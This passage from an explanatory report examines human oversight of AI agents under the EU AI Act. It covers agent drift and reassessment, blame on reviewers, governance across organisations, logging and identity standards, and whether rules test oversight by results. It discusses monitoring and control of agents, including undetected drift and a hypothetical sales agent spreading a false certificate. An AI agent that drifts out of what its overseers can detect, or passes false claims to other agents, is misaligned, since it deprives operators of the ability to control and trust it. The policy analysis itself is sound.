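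They present this as a poor fit between the law and the technology. Nannini and colleagues go further and conclude that some agents may not lawfully go on sale in the EU. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets the requirements on oversight, logging and robustness.
2. This assessment covers only the behaviour that the provider foresaw and tested. An unforeseen change that affects compliance or the system's purpose may count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment.
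3. If agents drift and the provider cannot detect it, the provider cannot tell whether the system is still the one it assessed.
4. The provider therefore cannot show that the system complies, and may not place it on the market.

Nannini and colleagues described this as the law already in force, but they wrote in April 2026, before the postponement. Their description is better understood as a prediction about the law in December 2027.

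The argument depends on whether anyone can trace the drift, so a slow agent with an unreadable memory might fail where a fast group with good records could pass. At a minimum, Nannini and colleagues want providers to save regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and permissions, compare its behaviour with what they originally tested, and reassess it when the difference exceeds a set limit. The purchasing company could do part of this by giving its agents the same hundred test orders every week.

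It is uncertain how many systems would fail to comply. Nannini and colleagues also say that no published method can yet demonstrate compliance for drift in groups of agents. If regulators strictly required such a demonstration, they would bar almost every high-risk group. They might instead accept snapshots and regular tests as proportionate, which would allow many more systems but leave some drift undetected.

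At the purchasing company, the limit of 100 unreviewed purchases would largely answer the objection to emergency stops, but not the objection to rollback.

### Who takes the blame?

Some critics think oversight rules can do harm even when companies follow them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people generally cannot do what such policies expect. The promise of a human check can then make a flawed system seem acceptable. Management at the purchasing company, for example, might accept agents that often misread certificates on the grounds that "a person approves every order". Green would reverse the burden of proof by making a government agency first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

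Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" compares the human operator of a system that fails to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator may take the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. If a worker is hurt by uncertified gloves, the record will show the reviewer's name beside the order, but not that she had six seconds to look at it. Nannini and colleagues cite a similar warning from the legal scholar Fink, who writes that the overseer under Article 14 may become a "liability sponge" for failures they could not realistically prevent.

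There are still good reasons to keep a responsible person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that someone must be able to understand a system and answer for it, and without such a person a company could blame its software for everything. People can also object to a harm that no rule describes. Nannini and colleagues report that in February 2026 the Spanish data protection authority confirmed that an organisation remains legally responsible for an agent it deploys, even when the agent acts autonomously, and that the Dutch authority took the same position.

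Under the regulators' position, a company cannot blame its agents, but it can still blame its reviewer internally. Holding people responsible for what they control can address both concerns. The head of purchasing decides how many agents and reviewers there are and which payments wait for approval, so she should be responsible for a queue that nobody could have read. Reviewers should be responsible for the cases they had the time and information to judge.

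### When the agents belong to several organisations

Article 14 is easiest to apply when one organisation controls everything. In a report funded by the Australian government, Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by how much governance the interacting agents are certain to share. This section adds the examples from the purchasing company.

| Tier | Example | Whose logs can the company read? | Whom can it stop? |
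|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | The 40 purchasing agents and their orchestrator | Everyone's | Every agent |
| Federated governance: several organisations follow agreed rules | A marketplace where suppliers' sales agents negotiate with the purchasing agents | Its own, and whatever the rules oblige others to share | Its own agents, and others only through the marketplace |
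| Open environments: agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority | Purchasing agents that deal with unknown sellers' agents across the internet | Its own | Its own agents |

The company has less power at each successive tier because it can control only software that it owns or that is covered by an agreement with the owner. In the marketplace, the company can suspend its own agents, but a sales agent that spreads a false certificate will keep dealing with other buyers until the marketplace removes it. The marketplace's rules must therefore establish in advance who keeps the joint log and who may suspend a member's agent. Organisations may also disagree about when to suspend an agent, since a seller loses money when its agent stops.

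On the open internet, the company may not know who runs the other agent. The company can refuse to deal with that agent, but has nobody to ask for its logs or to shut it down. Reid and colleagues conclude that controls then have to come from shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action.

Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act deals poorly with such cases. It assigns duties to the providers and deployers of particular systems, but the makers of tools that agents use are often neither. Providers must report serious incidents when they can establish a causal link to their system, which is difficult if each company has only part of the evidence. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office, or another central body, should pool the information companies must already submit. That could help investigators after an incident, but it would not help anyone stop the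 agents faster.

### Standards for identity and logging

Technical standards could help across company boundaries. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting one that covers logging, transparency and human oversight under the AI Act, and another specifically on AI system logs. Companies do not have to follow the standards, but once the EU has formally recognised them, a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The first standards are due at the end of 2026. Nannini and colleagues cite a report in which the think tank The Future Society expects the standards to fall short on agents.

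Work on agents' identities is at an earlier stage. A single agent may hold passwords for email, payments and customer records, but most identity systems were built for people with fairly stable jobs. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its request for comments included identity management. Nannini and colleagues recommend giving an agent credentials only for its next action, and keeping logs that separate what the user did from what the agent did. A common standard would let the purchasing company verify which supplier a sales agent represented, but not whether the agent was honest.

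### Does any rule test oversight by its results?

| Instrument | Status | What it asks for | Does it measure whether people catch failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Effective oversight, a means of stopping the system, logs | It requires effectiveness but sets no measure |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary | Developers of the most advanced models assess risks, including loss of control | No, and it says little about how to oversee agents |
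| Spanish guidance on agents | Guidance on binding data protection law | Human oversight when an agent combines three risky features | No |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | Limits on agents' access, and human approval at important points | It encourages companies to check that oversight still works |
| Illinois's SB 315 | State law | Audits | That depends on what the auditor examines |

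Under the Spanish guidance, an agent should have human oversight if it combines input from untrusted sources, access to sensitive data, and autonomous action that affects individuals. A purchasing agent that reads suppliers' emails, sees their bank details and pays self-employed sellers combines all three. The company could give the emails to a separate agent that has no access to payments, although a false statement could still pass from one agent to the other.

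Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is more specific to agents than the EU Act, but a company can ignore it without penalty. Illinois's approach could be stronger if auditors tested reviewers as well as checking paperwork. Records can confirm that a reviewer exists and has been trained, but they reveal little about whether she notices expired certificates. An auditor would learn more by planting 20 expired certificates in her queue and counting how many she catches.

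Nannini and colleagues argue that Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight during use, so providers need continuous records of what people were told, what they decided and why. This reading comes close to a test of results, but the text supports it only in part. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, and a provider might claim to have met that duty even if the deployer's staff approve everything. Records of decisions would also not show how many bad orders the reviewer missed.

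Providers usually assess their own systems, and outside assessment is required only in limited cases. Gardhouse and colleagues say that the accuracy standard describes how to measure accuracy but not what level is sufficient. An oversight standard could have the same weakness if it required companies to test their reviewers but set no minimum catch rate.

National authorities could fill some of this gap, since the Act and related EU law let them evaluate risky systems, demand documents and inspect premises without notice. An inspector could ask the purchasing company to run a test with planted certificates and show the results. But authorities will probably not have enough specialists for such work. The AI Office reportedly had 125 employees in late 2025, few of them experts on agents, and many member states were still setting up their own authorities in 2026.
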